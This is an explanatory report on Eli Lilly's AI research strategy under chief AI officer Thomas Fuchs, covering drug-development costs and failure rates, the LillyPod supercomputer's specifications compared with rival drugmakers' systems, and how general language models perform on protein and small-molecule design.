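# Eli Lilly's AI research strategy under Chief AI Officer Thomas Fuchs

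## Lilly, its first chief AI officer and the basics of drug discovery

Eli Lilly, an Indianapolis drugmaker about 150 years old, sells medicines for diabetes, obesity, cancer, Alzheimer's disease and immune disorders. Its first chief AI officer, the computer scientist Thomas Fuchs, told the trade magazine R&D World in January 2026 that Lilly had "about eight GPUs for research" when he joined in 2024, then 100, and then a supercomputer, which has 1,016 GPUs (Buntz, 2026, *Lilly's Chief AI Officer on the NVIDIA alliance*). A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, and developers use such chips to train and run most AI models. The interview also covered a joint laboratory with the chipmaker Nvidia and a plan for "agentic" laboratories, in which AI agents help plan experiments and automated equipment carries them out.

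### From target to pharmacy

A drug project usually starts with a target, the molecule in the body (most often a protein) that the drug should act on. Researchers look for evidence that blocking or stimulating it would help patients. When BioPharma Dive reported Fuchs's appointment, it pointed out that AI can help design a compound that binds to a target, but the compound will still fail in patients if scientists picked the wrong target.

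Once researchers have a target, chemists test large numbers of compounds against it. A compound that shows some activity is a hit. Most hits would make bad drugs because they bind weakly, bind to many other things as well, or break down in the liver within minutes. Chemists pick the more promising ones and improve them until they have a lead, a compound good enough to justify serious investment. In the next stage, lead optimisation, they make and test many variants of the lead. They want several properties at once, and a change that makes the molecule bind more tightly to the target can easily make it toxic or stop the gut from absorbing it. The field groups most of the properties other than binding under the acronym ADMET, which covers how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolises and excretes a drug, and how toxic it is. The stage ends when the company chooses a single candidate.

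Most of this happens in a wet lab, a laboratory that handles physical samples such as cells, proteins and chemicals. In a dry lab, researchers use computers to predict how a molecule will behave before anyone makes it. Some dry labs now use foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many narrower tasks.

The candidate next goes through preclinical tests in cell cultures and animals to see whether it is toxic and whether it has the intended effect. In the United States, the company then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it in people. *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* puts the usual size of phase 1 trials at 20 to 80 people and phase 2 trials at 100 to 300. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, while phase 2 gives a fuller picture of whether the drug works. According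 to *Trained Immunity*, an overview of drug development, companies often split phase 2 into phase 2a, which looks for a first clinical effect in patients, and phase 2b, which settles the dose. Phase 3 compares the drug with existing treatments in many more people. If the results hold up, the company submits the whole record to the regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug.

The company also has to manufacture the drug in large quantities and to a consistent standard. Fuchs argued on a 2025 podcast from Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, that a company that applied AI only to discovery would get stuck in development, and one that also fixed development would get stuck in manufacturing.

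### How long it takes and how often it fails

The median drug took 10 years to get through clinical development in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drugmakers and tracks the whole industry. The figure was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Part of the increase came from recruiting patients, which took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Another part came from the gaps between trials, which grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

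IQVIA's ten years leave out the laboratory work. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the length of each stage separately, using trial contracts and FDA records from 2000 to 2018. It puts the nonclinical stage before the first human trial at 31 months. Adding that to IQVIA's figure gives roughly twelve and a half years, which fits the range of 10 to 15 years in *Trained Immunity*. The 2024 paper's own total, from the start of nonclinical work to approval, is a little under ten years, probably in part because its data are older.

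Failure rates are harder to establish, and public figures for the earliest stages are scarce. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) summarises a model that Paul and colleagues built in 2010 from the records of 13 large drugmakers and Lilly's internal data. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives newer figures for the clinical stages, covering 2014 to 2023 and drawn from the company's Citeline database. The table shows these figures side by side. Months are counted from the start of one stage to the start of the next, since stages overlap, and costs are cash outlays for a single drug in 2018 dollars.

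| Stage | Success rate, Paul and colleagues' 2010 model | Success rate, Sertkaya and colleagues | Success rate, Norstella | Months, Sertkaya and colleagues | Cost, Sertkaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 80% | – | – | – | – |
| Hit to lead | 75% | – | – | – | – |
| Lead optimisation | 85% | – | – | – | – |
| Preclinical tests | 69% | 68% | – | 31.2 | $11.8m |
| Phase 1 | 54% | 60% | 47% | 16.6 | $7.1m |
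| Phase 2 | 34% | 36% | 28% | 27.2 | $21.0m |
| Phase 3 | 70% | 66% | 55% | 25.9 | $89.3m |
| Regulator's review | 91% | 88% | 92% | 16.2 | $2.6m |

Few drug projects succeed because the success rates of the steps multiply, even though no single step before phase 2 has a very low rate. In the 2010 model, about 35% of projects that start with a target produce a drug fit to test in people, and about 12% of those drugs reach the market. Overall, about 4% of projects succeed, or roughly one in 24. According to Norstella's more recent figures, only 6.7% of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval.

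Phase 2 is the biggest hurdle in all three columns because it is often the first serious test of whether acting on the target helps patients. Results in animals and cell cultures can be misleading on this point, and so can a very well-made compound. *Six decades of evidence*, published in September 2026, puts the clinical failure rate at between about 80% and 91% since the 1960s and attributes some 77% of reported failures to biological factors. The paper is a reply to a critic, and the dispute is partly about how much companies' decisions in running trials are to blame, so the 77% is best read as a count of the recorded reasons.

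Success rates have also been falling, most of all in phase 1, where they went from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in the latest three-year window. Norstella attributes the decline to companies using biological markers to stop ineffective drugs sooner, moving into diseases that scientists understand less well, and dropping drugs that might work but would not sell in crowded markets. Some of the decline therefore reflects good management, but phase 3 rates have dipped too, and failures there are more expensive. Estimates also depend on the method of counting. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, give 10% as the customary benchmark for clinical success and criticise the phase-by-phase approach behind many such estimates as biased. For 2025, Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds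 Credible Signal*, reports no change across the industry, apart from a small, early exception for AI-enabled programmes at young companies.

### What it costs

Failure also explains why estimates of the cost of a drug differ so much. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a company spends an average of $172.7 million in cash on one successful drug, including studies after approval. Counting failed drugs raises the average to $515.8 million, and adding the cost of capital, at 11% a year, raises it to $879.3 million.

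Dividing the cost of a stage by the chance that a drug entering it will reach the market gives the stage's cost per approved drug, including failures. Nonclinical work costs $11.8 million per candidate, and 8.5% of candidates reach the market, so each approved drug requires about $139 million of nonclinical work, nearly all of it spent on candidates that failed. Phase 3 costs more than seven times as much per drug, but most drugs that get that far succeed, so the same division gives about $154 million. Nonclinical work accounts for 6.8% of the total cash cost before failures are counted and 27% after. Its share rises to 40% when capital costs are included, because the company spends that money first and waits longest to recover it.

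Other estimates are much higher. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, which follows 20 of the largest drugmakers, puts the average cost at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. In 2010 it was $1.19 billion, according to Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*. Deloitte works from the companies' total research spending and their late-stage drugs, while Sertkaya and colleagues start from the cost of treating each trial patient. Deloitte's approach gives more weight to large companies' overheads and abandoned programmes, so it is probably the closer guide for a company of Lilly's size.

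### Fuchs and his post

Lilly announced Fuchs's appointment on 8 October 2024, and he started on 21 October. According to Eli Lilly's *Lilly appoints Thomas J. Fuchs as the company's first chief AI officer* (2024), he leads AI across drug discovery, clinical trials, manufacturing, commercial activities and internal functions.

Fuchs's background is in machine learning for medicine, chiefly cancer diagnosis, not drug design. He took a master's degree in technical mathematics in Graz and a doctorate in machine learning at ETH Zurich. He told the Intercontinental Exchange podcast that the field's largest conference drew 400 people at the time. He worked at the California Institute of Technology and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, then at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The best known of the three companies he founded is Paige, which builds models that help pathologists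 find cancer in tissue samples. The Org's *Thomas Fuchs* lists him as Paige's chief scientific officer from 2017 to 2020. Paige had raised $125 million by the time he joined Lilly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Eli Lilly snags chief AI officer from Mount Sinai*. From 2020 he was dean and first head of the department for AI and human health at Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system.

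Posts like his had become common by then. BioPharma Dive notes that Pfizer, Merck KGaA and GSK have similar executives, who typically report to the chief information or chief digital officer. At Lilly that officer is Diogo Rau, who spoke for the company in the announcement. Fierce Pharma's *Lilly debuts Nvidia supercomputer with fanfare* describes Rau and Fuchs, who was still in the post, opening the new supercomputer, LillyPod, in February 2026. No report of Fuchs's departure had appeared by early December 2026.

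Daniel Skovronsky is Lilly's chief scientific officer and president of Lilly Research Laboratories, according to RTTNews' *Lilly launches TuneLab AI drug discovery platform*. David Ricks is chief executive. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Lilly CEOs past and present describe company's ups and downs* (2026) covers a public conversation he had with two of his predecessors in December 2026, when he still held the post. On the podcast, Fuchs credited "Dave and Dan", evidently Ricks and Skovronsky, with seeing the future of AI before they hired him.

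Ricks, however, says that general AI systems are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they are trained on human language (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). He wants many narrow models, each for one kind of prediction. He estimates that predicting protein structure, the field's most celebrated success, represents perhaps a thousandth of the kinds of problems in drug discovery.

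### What Lilly had before October 2024

Fuchs says that when he arrived, Lilly was already using language models in "hundreds of examples" to improve office work and workflows, and he credits Rau for this. In June 2024 the company had also begun working with OpenAI on drug-resistant microbes, according to the business school IMD. Long before that, in 1989, it had bought a Cray-2 supercomputer.

Lilly lacked the means to train its own large models, including any trained on its chemistry. It could still have hundreds of uses for AI with only about eight research GPUs, because a company can use a language model through a supplier's servers without owning any GPUs. Another obstacle was that many of the company's chemists had been very successful working one way, Fuchs said, and winning them over meant explaining at length what AI can and cannot do. He described the work modestly, saying that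 teams repeatedly try and fail to model something, and after months often have only a better understanding of the problem.

### Why Lilly is spending the money

Rau explained the company's motive to Fierce in February 2026: "We're trying to escape the traditional pharma industry life cycle." He meant its high peaks and its deep troughs, which can last for decades. He said breaking out of this cycle was probably his greatest long-term concern.

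The cycle comes from patents. While a patent lasts, a successful drug can earn enormous sums. When the patent expires, other companies can sell copies and the price collapses. The drug's maker needs a replacement ready by then, but given the failure rates above, it cannot count on having one.

Lilly's drug tirzepatide, which it sells as Mounjaro for diabetes and Zepbound for obesity, brought in $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2024, according to BioWorld. Lilly has since become the first drugmaker to reach a market value of $1 trillion. It uses income from the drug to pay for its AI work, according to the headline of the Irish Times' *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on 'App Store' for scientists* (2026).

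Deloitte's figures suggest that Rau has reason to worry. The firm projects a 7.0% annual return on the late-stage drugs of the 20 companies it follows. Without the class of weight-loss and diabetes drugs that includes tirzepatide, the projected return is 2.9%, and that figure fell between 2024 and 2025.

The patents on Lilly's biggest weight-loss drugs should expire in the 2030s, according to AI Directory, which summarises a Financial Times report. A molecule that enters its first human trial in 2026 and takes the median ten years would reach patients in about 2036. At that pace, Lilly's laboratories must find new drugs more or less now to replace tirzepatide's income. Rau hopes that AI can help cut the usual timeline to five years.

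## The computing: from eight GPUs to 1,016

The research computing Fuchs found at Lilly in 2024 amounted to about eight GPUs, the number Nvidia puts in one of its standard server units. Lilly later expanded to 100 GPUs, though Fuchs did not say when. It announced the third step, to 1,016 GPUs, on 28 October 2025 in a press release, *Lilly partners with NVIDIA to build the industry's most powerful AI supercomputer* (Eli Lilly, 2025). Assembly took four months, according to Nvidia's *Now Live*, and Lilly opened the machine in Indianapolis on 25 February 2026. Buntz (2026), in *Eli Lilly’s LillyPod supercomputer goes live with 1,016 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reported that it was by then in production-scale use for genomics, molecule design, imaging and manufacturing.

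Fuchs attributed the increase to the size of individual problems. "We need hundreds of GPUs to just find one antibody," he told Fierce Pharma. By that estimate, eight GPUs were not nearly enough for one search, and 1,016 can run only a few at a time.

Lilly and Nvidia call the installation an "AI factory", meaning a single system that takes in data, trains models, adapts them and runs them for users. Running a model, known as inference, puts different demands on the hardware than training does, which matters for the performance figures below.

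### How the machine is built

The chip is Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, or B300. It has two pieces of silicon joined so closely that software treats them as one GPU, with up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory beside them. Nvidia credits most of the chip's speed on AI work to circuits called Tensor Cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in a single instruction. These circuits suit neural networks well because most of the computation in neural networks is multiplying and adding up large grids of numbers.

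A DGX B300 unit has eight of these chips, with fast direct links between them, and draws about 14 kilowatts according to Nvidia. LillyPod has 127 units. Nvidia sells the units, network, storage and software together as a DGX SuperPOD, and LillyPod was the first SuperPOD to use the B300 model. The design document (Nvidia, 2025) specifies blocks of 64 units, so LillyPod is one unit short of two full blocks.

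The network matters nearly as much as the chips. When engineers divide the training of a large model among many GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange results after every step, so one slow link can keep hundreds of them waiting. In Nvidia's design, each GPU has two connections, which run through separate sets of switches. If a cable or switch fails, training continues at half the bandwidth instead of crashing. LillyPod uses Nvidia's Ethernet version of this network, with nearly 5,000 connections and more than 1,000 pounds of fibre cable.

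Lilly said in its release that GPUs, storage and related systems all communicate over "just one high-speed network". Nvidia's standard design puts storage on a separate network so that loading data does not slow traffic between GPUs. Either Lilly departed from that design or its press office simplified the description.

Storage has to be fast because training reads the same data many times. Lilly's genomics team works with 700 terabytes, more than twice what the GPUs can hold in memory. For a two-block machine, Nvidia recommends total read speeds of 160 to 500 gigabytes a second. At those speeds, one pass through the genomics data would take between 23 and 73 minutes. Training also stops whenever the machine saves a copy of a partly trained model, which can be terabytes in size.

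Lilly manages all this with Nvidia's Mission Control software, which monitors the hardware, handles failures automatically and shares out the GPUs. In the standard design, long training jobs wait in a queue, while a second scheduling program can give a user a whole GPU or a fraction of one. That suits a company where a few teams want hundreds of GPUs for weeks and many employees want only a little computing time.

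The 127 units draw 14 kilowatts each, or about 1.8 megawatts in total, not counting the network, storage and cooling. Lilly housed the machine in existing buildings and cools it with liquid, using a chilled-water system it already had. According to the October release, the supercomputer "will run on 100% renewable electricity". By February, Nvidia was describing this as a Lilly goal for 2030 in its account of the opening, and Lilly also presents it as an aim under its 2030 goals on its LillyPod page. The October sentence did mention the company's 2030 commitments, so Lilly may have meant the later date, but most readers would have taken it as a promise about the machine from the day it opened.

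### What "9,000 petaflops" means

Lilly and Nvidia say LillyPod delivers more than 9,000 petaflops. A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. This is consistent with Nvidia's rating of 72 petaflops for one DGX B300 in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits, since 127 units would total 9,144 petaflops.

Nvidia puts the machine's total GPU memory at over 290 terabytes, which matches 1,016 chips at 288 gigabytes each, or about 293 terabytes. But its specification for the finished eight-GPU unit lists 2.1 terabytes, less than the roughly 2.3 terabytes that eight chips at 288 gigabytes would give. At 2.1 terabytes each, the 127 units would total about 267 terabytes.

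The 9,000 petaflops also depend on a shortcut in which developers force half of a model's numbers to zero in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip the multiplications that involve them. Nvidia calls ratings that include this shortcut "sparse" and ratings that don't "dense". It rates a single Blackwell Ultra chip in FP8 at 5 petaflops dense and 10 sparse. LillyPod's total works out at 9 per chip, so it must be a sparse rating. Most training runs cannot use the shortcut, and without it the machine's peak is about 4,600 petaflops. Real jobs run below that peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

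LillyPod's rating is twice as high in FP4, which stores each number in 4 bits. Nvidia rates each unit at 144 petaflops in this format, or about 18,300 for LillyPod. Shorter numbers use less memory and need simpler circuits to multiply, so a chip can process more of them in the same time. They are also less precise, because four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 256 for eight bits.

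A model whose numbers could take only 16 values would ordinarily lose a good deal of accuracy. Nvidia's version of FP4 reduces this loss by dividing the numbers into groups of 16 and giving each group its own 8-bit scale factor. The four bits then only have to record where a value lies within its group's range. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits, which is why Nvidia reports a memory saving of about 1.8 times over FP8 rather than two. Nvidia says the loss of accuracy is often less than 1%.

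FP4 is most useful for inference. Buntz (2026), in *Six months in, Lilly says its supercomputer is starting to change*, reports that Lilly runs an open-weight language model of about 550 billion parameters in this format. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that others can run it. At 4.5 bits each, the parameters need about 310 gigabytes, which leaves most of one unit's memory free. In a 16-bit format, they would need 1,100 gigabytes.

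FP4 speeds up real work less than peak ratings suggest. Without the sparsity shortcut, a Blackwell Ultra chip's FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak. Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* describes an industry benchmark in which 512 of these chips trained a large language model in FP4 in 64.6 minutes, 1.9 times as fast as an earlier run in FP8. The earlier run used the previous generation of chips, so some of the speedup may come from the newer hardware.

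### Why the Top500 list is no guide

The Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, uses the Linpack test, in which a machine solves a huge system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Engineers and physicists often need that precision because small rounding errors build up over a long calculation. Most neural networks tolerate lower precision, so designers of AI chips have been giving up 64-bit performance to make room for more low-precision performance.

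The two measures differ widely for BioHive-2, a supercomputer that the drug-discovery company Recursion opened in Salt Lake City in 2024. Nvidia credits it with 2 exaflops (2,000 petaflops) of AI performance, while TOP500's *Recursion* lists its Linpack result as 23.3 petaflops.

Lilly had not disclosed a Linpack result when it announced its machine, and the result would probably be embarrassingly low. Exxact, a hardware vendor, lists a DGX B300 at 10 teraflops (0.01 petaflops) in 64-bit arithmetic, against 296 teraflops for the previous model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* confirms that Nvidia traded 64-bit speed for FP4 speed in the newer chip. By Exxact's figure, 127 units would total about 1.3 petaflops, a small fraction of what BioHive-2 achieved with half as many chips of an older generation. Low 64-bit speed doesn't hinder neural network training, but it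 could matter for some simulations of chemistry from first principles, which chemists usually run in 64 bits.

Precision also explains Rau's claim to Fierce Pharma that each GPU is "7 million times as powerful" as Lilly's old Cray-2. A Cray-2 could perform at most about 1.9 billion operations a second. Seven million times that is about 13 petaflops, close to one Blackwell Ultra chip's dense rating for 4-bit (FP4) numbers. But the Cray worked in 64-bit numbers, and the new chip is about 650 times as fast at that precision, by Exxact's figures.

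### Is it the most powerful in pharma?

In October 2025, Lilly said it was building "the most powerful supercomputer owned and operated by a pharmaceutical company". Recursion had made much the same claim for BioHive-2. In *Lilly says it’s building pharma’s most powerful AI supercomputer with Nvidia*, Buntz (2025) compared the two by number of GPUs, 1,016 in Lilly's machine and 504 in Recursion's. The gap in performance is wider because Lilly's chips are newer. LillyPod's FP8 rating is about four and a half times that of BioHive-2, with the shortcut counted for both.

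On 16 March 2026, 19 days after LillyPod's ribbon-cutting, Roche said it had added 2,176 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, for a total of more than 3,500. Roche (2026) called this "the pharmaceutical industry's largest announced hybrid-cloud AI factory", meaning that it owns some of the computing and rents the rest. The 2,176 new GPUs are on premises, according to SelectScience's *Roche opens NVIDIA AI factory to accelerate the development of new therapeutics* (2026), so Roche has more than twice as many GPUs as LillyPod even without the rented ones. But they are spread across sites in the United States and Europe, so they do not form a single machine that could use all its chips on one model.

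Bristol Myers Squibb (BMS) followed on 20 July with a purchase covered in BNN Bloomberg's *Bristol Myers buys Nvidia’s latest AI computing system for drug research* (2026). Nvidia's *Bristol Myers Squibb Building Life Science Industry’s Most Advanced AI Factory* describes eight racks of a newer design, Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs in each. The total is only 576 GPUs, but each is much faster. Nvidia rates a rack at 3,600 petaflops for inference in FP4, so eight racks provide 28,800, the same total that TechRadar gives for a machine of this size.

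To make the four as comparable as the published ratings allow, the table gives all speeds in dense FP8, calculated from Nvidia's ratings for each chip or unit. The Roche figure assumes its Blackwell chips run at the same rate as Lilly's, and the BMS figure leaves out an older machine the company already runs.

| Machine | GPUs | Peak speed in FP8, petaflops | GPU memory, terabytes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
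| Recursion, BioHive-2 | 504 | about 1,000 | 40 | Running since 2024 |
| Lilly, LillyPod | 1,016 | about 4,600 | 267–293 | Running since February 2026 |
| Roche, own sites only | 2,176 | about 9,800 | – | Announced as operating, March 2026 |
| BMS, new system | 576 | about 10,100 | 166 | Due in early 2027 |

Each company has chosen a measure by which it leads. Roche counts GPUs, including rented ones. Lilly goes by a single machine that it owns, and BMS goes by operations per second under one owner. In August 2026 PharmaVoice asked Rory Kelleher, who develops Nvidia's business in life sciences, about the discrepancy. He said that the BMS system would be the industry's most advanced by operations per second, and that other companies go by the number of GPUs or by a single system.

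Nvidia is hardly a neutral judge, since it supplied all four. Two years earlier, the same executive, Kelleher, had written Nvidia's announcement of BioHive-2, *Drug Discovery, STAT! NVIDIA, Recursion Speed Pharma R&D With AI Supercomputer*, which called that machine "the largest system in the pharmaceutical industry". Nvidia's *Lilly Deploys World's Largest, Most Powerful AI Factory for Drug Discovery* later gave that distinction to Lilly.

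Lilly's claim still holds in December 2026 if "supercomputer" means a single machine that is already running and belongs to a drugmaker. That should change when the BMS system starts running, which the companies expect in the first quarter of 2027. The BMS system will have more than twice LillyPod's peak speed in either format, though LillyPod will keep a clear lead in memory. The phrase "owned and operated by a pharmaceutical company" also excludes rented capacity and drug-discovery firms owned by technology groups, such as Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs.

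### "Quite modest"

Fuchs played down the title, telling Buntz that LillyPod was "still quite modest" next to all the data centres now being built.

He is right about the scale. Nvidia's design document for the SuperPOD lists configurations of up to 8,192 GPUs, eight times LillyPod's size, and allows for bigger ones. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 GPUs. Each of these older GPUs had less than half the FP8 speed of one of Lilly's, but Colossus still had more than 40 times LillyPod's computing power. The biggest clusters of late 2026 are larger still. LillyPod can train specialised models of molecules and cells, but it is too small to train a general-purpose language model that could keep pace with the leading ones.

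Fuchs said that most of the world's computing goes to things that "don't improve the human condition, like optimizing social media". He told Buntz that if 10% of all computing served human health, "we would be in a totally different place."

It is hard to say how far off that is, since nobody tracks the world's computing by purpose, and the same general-purpose model may be used for both biology and advertising. The wish also assumes that computing is what medicine lacks most, but in the same interview Fuchs described two limits that ten times as many GPUs would not change. He named data as a limiting factor, and said that no one can speed up a cancer or neurology trial because its pace depends on biology.

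Fuchs's better argument is that more computing changes what scientists try. Emerj's *Scaling Scientific R&D with AI Supercomputing Infrastructure* reports that he calls the supercomputer "a telescope", an instrument that lets researchers ask questions they could not ask before. A team with eight GPUs plans small models on limited data because nothing else will run. Lilly says a productive wet-lab team can make and test about 2,000 molecular ideas per target in a year, while LillyPod can evaluate billions. But those billions are predictions rather than physical experiments, and they are only as good as the models that make them.

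### Owning or renting

Lilly could have rented GPUs from a cloud provider. At the opening, Buntz asked whether owning them gives the company a lasting advantage or only "early access to a capability competitors will eventually match".

Lilly's most valuable raw material is its unpublished record of experiments, and owning its machine lets the company control where that record goes and who can read it. Secrecy alone is not a decisive reason to own rather than rent, since cloud providers also offer secure storage and dedicated hardware, and Roche rents part of its capacity. But with its own machine, Lilly does not have to negotiate terms with a provider and trust it to keep them.

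Heavy use is a stronger argument for owning GPUs. An owner pays for a GPU even when it is idle, while a renter pays by the hour, so owning makes sense for a company that can keep its chips busy. BMS has run an Nvidia SuperPOD for about three years, and Erin Davis, the vice president behind its new machine, says of the existing one, "We're saturated." She was explaining in a post on the seller's website why BMS needed another machine, but BMS did then pay for it. Lilly has published no comparable account of how busy LillyPod is.

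Owning the hardware also changes how freely employees use it. In June 2026 Fuchs wrote that Lilly offers language models from LillyPod across the company with no token or budget limits. Tokens are the word fragments by which suppliers usually charge. A scientist who has to justify every bill will try fewer things, but on a machine Lilly has already paid for, an extra hour costs little more than the electricity. The number of GPUs is still limited, so heavy use of language models can leave research teams waiting for GPUs they want for training.

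Fuchs described the arrangement as "controlling our own destiny", and argued that no private company should decide what AI research drugmakers may pursue. An AI supplier can change its prices, withdraw a model or block certain questions about biology. Lilly avoids these risks when it runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, but it has become more dependent on Nvidia, which supplies the chips, network, management software and support. Fuchs told Fierce Pharma that Lilly would not start making its own GPUs, though he added "for now" with a smile.

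Lilly and Nvidia announced LillyPod without a price. The figure of up to $1 billion that often appears beside it is for their joint laboratory. Running all year, 1,016 GPUs provide about 8.9 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $36 million to rent at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. Electricity for the GPUs Lilly owns would cost little more than $1 million a year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Most of the cost of owning them is therefore the purchase price, so each hour of useful work would cost nearly twice as much if the GPUs were busy only half the time.

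The purchase also loses value quickly. A Rubin chip is almost four times as fast in FP8 as one of Lilly's, and BMS says its new system will deliver up to ten times the performance per megawatt of its predecessor. A company that rents can move to newer chips when its contract ends. BioHive-2, which is owned, entered the Top500 at number 35 in June 2024 and had dropped to 76 by November 2025, although its score had not changed.

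Some companies both own and rent computing capacity. Recursion supplemented its first supercomputer with rented Nvidia capacity, and Roche's hybrid follows the same logic of owning enough for the steady load and renting for the peaks. The sums above are small either way for a company with Lilly's income, and the convenience of unmetered computing may justify owning even if renting would be somewhat cheaper.

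It is harder to argue that Lilly will keep a lead over rivals, because anyone with the money can buy the same hardware. Roche passed Lilly on the number of GPUs within three weeks of LillyPod's opening, and BMS ordered a faster machine within five months. Rau does not expect benefits for the medicines now being worked on until "the 2030s at the earliest". BMS bought its second machine about three years after its first began running. On a similar schedule, Lilly would replace or extend LillyPod in about 2029, before any drug that LillyPod helped to discover is likely to reach patients.

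## The data and the models trained on it

LillyPod can train models only on existing data, which are scarce in drug discovery. Fuchs explains this scarcity by comparing biology with text, where AI has had its greatest success.

### Why Fuchs thinks language models are not enough

A language model divides text into discrete tokens, which are separate items from a fixed list with nothing in between, and learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Fuchs told Buntz that language suits this method because it is structured and discrete, and because developers have the whole internet to train on.

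Cell biology offers much less of this. The amount of a protein in a cell can take any value, it changes from minute to minute, and many ways of measuring it kill the cell. On the Intercontinental Exchange podcast, Fuchs also argued that language came from human brains and is about 100,000 years old, while the machinery of a single cell took billions of years to evolve and is too complex for human language to describe. Language models "will never be able to solve that," he said. He wants dedicated models for tasks such as finding hits, designing molecules and predicting toxicity, with language models coordinating them.

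The argument from age proves little, because the solar system is older than life on Earth and astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead. The argument about data is better, but it fits some parts of biology more than others. DNA has four letters and proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so their sequences are as discrete as text, and public databases hold enormous numbers of them. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes a model trained on protein data that improved predictably as the model and the data grew, as language models do. OpenAI also warns that good scores on computer tests of protein models may not lead to good results in the laboratory. Fuchs's contrast holds best for things a sequence does not record, such as how much of a protein a cell makes, when it makes it, and what happens to the rest of the cell when a drug blocks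 it.

Lilly's chief executive, Ricks, makes a more pessimistic version of the argument. In a podcast interview in October 2026, he suggested that humans may know only 10% of biology, according to DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长* (2026). Nobody can measure that share, but if the figure is roughly right, a model trained only on written text lacks most of the knowledge a drug designer needs.

### What general models could do by late 2026

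Protein design is a good test of "never" because a laboratory can check within weeks whether a new protein binds to its target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins meant to bind tightly to a target. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and the models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the model and the set-up, between 22.6% and 35.1% of designs bound, compared with 10% to 15% typically in the field. Outside laboratories made and tested the proteins, and one of them, Adaptyv, did not know which Claude model had designed each protein.

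Claude chose the attachment site on the target, then ran specialist models that anyone can download. Some generate protein shapes, some choose the amino acids, and others predict whether two proteins will fit together. Anthropic supplied about 30,000 tokens of instructions on how to run such a campaign. A run against all the targets at once could use up to 12,500 GPU-hours. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude learned no protein physics and that the advance lies in coordinating specialist tools through ordinary language. Fuchs had described the same division of labour a year earlier.

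A result from OpenAI is harder to reconcile with his view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design protein structures and sequences through reasoning and code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 worked out the three-dimensional shapes of small binders, then specialist models chose the amino acids and picked the designs to test. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound, with at least one success on each of five targets. RFdiffusion, a specialist model for protein shapes, reached 19% in its original paper, but that was a separate experiment, so the comparison is rough.

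In the second test, GPT-6 models rewrote parts of antibodies that already worked, which is easier than designing them from scratch. Of 182 rewritten nanobodies, a small type of antibody, 128 bound, as did 179 of 272 altered fragments of antibody drugs. On a computer benchmark called MotifBench, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. "Never" already looks wrong for protein shapes, though specialist models still have the better laboratory record.

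General models have done worse on small molecules, which are compounds of a few dozen atoms found in most pills. *SMDD-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 502 design tasks, and the best of them, GPT-5.4, solved 40.2%. It solved 57.6% of the lead-optimisation tasks, which made up two-thirds of the test, but only 1.7% of those that involved building a molecule around fragments already placed in a protein's pocket. It solved none of those that involved identifying the points in a pocket where drugs usually attach. Software scored the answers, so even the successes are predictions. The models also predate GPT-6.

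Training a language model further on the life sciences had helped only a little by mid-2026. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the specialised model scored 27.5% on a medicinal chemistry test OpenAI designed, against 25.1% for the general GPT-5.5.

Language models also have trouble choosing experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five models the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria are based on what each laboratory decided, which may not always have been the best choice.

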